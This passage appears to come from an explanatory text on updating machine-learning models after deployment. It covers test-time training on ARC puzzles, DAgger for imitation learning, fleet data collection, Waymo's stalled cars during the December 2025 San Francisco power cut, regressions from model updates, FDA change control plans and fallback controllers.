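On 400 public puzzles, this raised the accuracy of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%, though some of the gain came from the voting. In tests with a smaller model, leaving out the transformed grids cut the number of solved puzzles by 55%. Training on isolated pairs instead of whole practice prompts cut it by 38%, and sharing one adapter across all puzzles cut it by 24%.

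The method scored 61.9% on the public puzzles in its best combination with a program-writing system, but an ensemble submitted for official testing scored 47.5% on hidden ones. The hidden puzzles may differ more from the training data, and the language model's pretraining data may have included some of the public puzzles.

Later systems kept the approach. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, scored 24.03% on hidden puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) reports that a later version reached 29.72%.

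Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026), in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, studied two small networks with no language pretraining. Training them on about 20 times as many practice examples per puzzle raised their scores in every comparison, typically by five or six percentage points, but took more than ten times as much computing time. One network solved 35.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it started from random weights on each one, and 40.0% with the best pretraining. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but most of that network's ability clearly came from training on each puzzle rather than from pretraining.

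The practice answers have to be correct. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, found that the gain from training on each ARC task disappeared when they corrupted the answers. Entropy minimisation has no correct answers to train on.

A program that scores attempts can replace the examples. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to one open problem at a time, with 50 rounds of 512 attempts, for about $500. They weighted each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its reward, so with β = 3, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 1. The code this produced for a graphics-chip calculation ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry. This is much easier than correcting a model for general use, because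 one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof, and the model needn't be good at anything else afterwards.

### Corrections on the states a policy reaches

If the correct answers have changed, a developer needs new labels. After a drift alarm, developers usually label recent cases and retrain on old and new data together. For a policy, meaning a model that chooses actions, the source of those cases also matters.

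Suppose a policy imitates an expert driver and makes a mistake on 0.1% of the states the expert visits. After its first mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. With an error rate of ε and T steps, the expected number of wrong steps is then at most about

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

This gives 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 20 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length quadruples the number of wrong steps.

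Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones, retrain and repeat.

ALVINN's shifted images imitated such states, whereas DAgger collects real ones. If the policy now makes a mistake in 0.1% of the states it reaches itself, and loses five steps each time before it recovers, the expected loss is 0.5 steps in a task of 100 steps and 1 step in a task of 200. This linear growth depends on recovery being possible, since corrections to later states can't help if one mistake sends the car over a cliff.

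Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game. More data from the expert's own driving didn't stop the imitator from falling off the track, but after 15 rounds of DAgger it no longer fell off. On a real road, DAgger requires letting a flawed policy drive, so companies have used safety drivers who take over when necessary. Each takeover records a state the software reached and the driver's correction, but only for failures the driver noticed.

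### Failures from a fleet

A company with thousands of cars can't label everything the cars record. In a 2021 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, described 221 triggers that selected recordings from customers' cars, for example when the camera and the radar disagreed. Engineers wrote these triggers by hand, so they still had to guess what trouble would look like, though they didn't have to know the right response.

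On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disrupted Waymo's driverless taxis. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected up to 130,000 customers and that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its software already treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and so many requests came at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts so that the cars would proceed more decisively.

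This is the company's own account, and it doesn't mention retraining a network on recordings from that day. It does show the advantage of a fleet, since every car can receive a correction for a problem that only some encountered.

### Updates that break what worked

An update can also spread a new fault to every car. Suppose an old model is right on 900 of 1,000 test cases and its replacement on 930. The new model may have fixed 60 cases and broken 30. Akyürek and colleagues' method raised average accuracy across 27 language tasks from 50.5% to 57.8%, but lowered accuracy on one of them, evaluating logical expressions, from 85.7% to 80.4%. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that an update that makes a model more accurate can make a person and the model less accurate together, because the person has learned when to trust the old version. Developers therefore need to rerun old tests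 and compare individual cases as well as averages.

In the United States, a significant change to a model in a medical device could require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency now lets makers include a plan for future changes in the original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects.

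Such a plan could have covered new thresholds for the X-ray network that missed almost all the oedema at Stanford. The network's maker could have proposed setting them on several hundred labelled X-rays from each new hospital, checking them on other X-rays, and accepting a stated number of extra false alarms. TENT would be harder to approve, because each batch produces a version of the model that nobody has tested. A plan also covers only the changes its maker anticipated, so an unexpected shift could still require a new application.

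### Written rules as a fallback

Niu and colleagues added a written rule to their own adaptation method. A collapsed model's predictions have almost no entropy, so the software restores the original weights if the running average of the entropy falls below a set value. For the vision transformer on images sorted by class, this rule raised accuracy on snowy images from 19.7% to 49.1%. To write it, the researchers had to foresee collapse and know how to recognise it, though they didn't have to foresee snow.

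In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described a general version of this arrangement for control systems. A complex controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, well-understood one takes over before the system leaves the range of states from which the simpler one can recover. Engineers have to work out that range in advance, but they don't need to list every cause of trouble as long as each one affects something the system measures. If the trigger for switching relies on the model's own uncertainty, it may miss cases where the model is wrong but reports low uncertainty. The trigger should therefore use a separate measurement where possible, such as the distance to the car ahead.

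The fallback action needs as much thought as the trigger. Stopping and asking a person is reasonable for one uncertain car on a quiet street. Waymo wrote that it had set up its confirmation requests during early deployment and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its engineers had anticipated dark traffic lights, but the procedure couldn't keep up when the lights failed across much of a city. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if remote staff deal with each car separately. Tests of such a fallback therefore have to include many cars triggering it at once. They should also include a failure of the mobile network, since a car that can't reach the remote staff needs another rule to follow.
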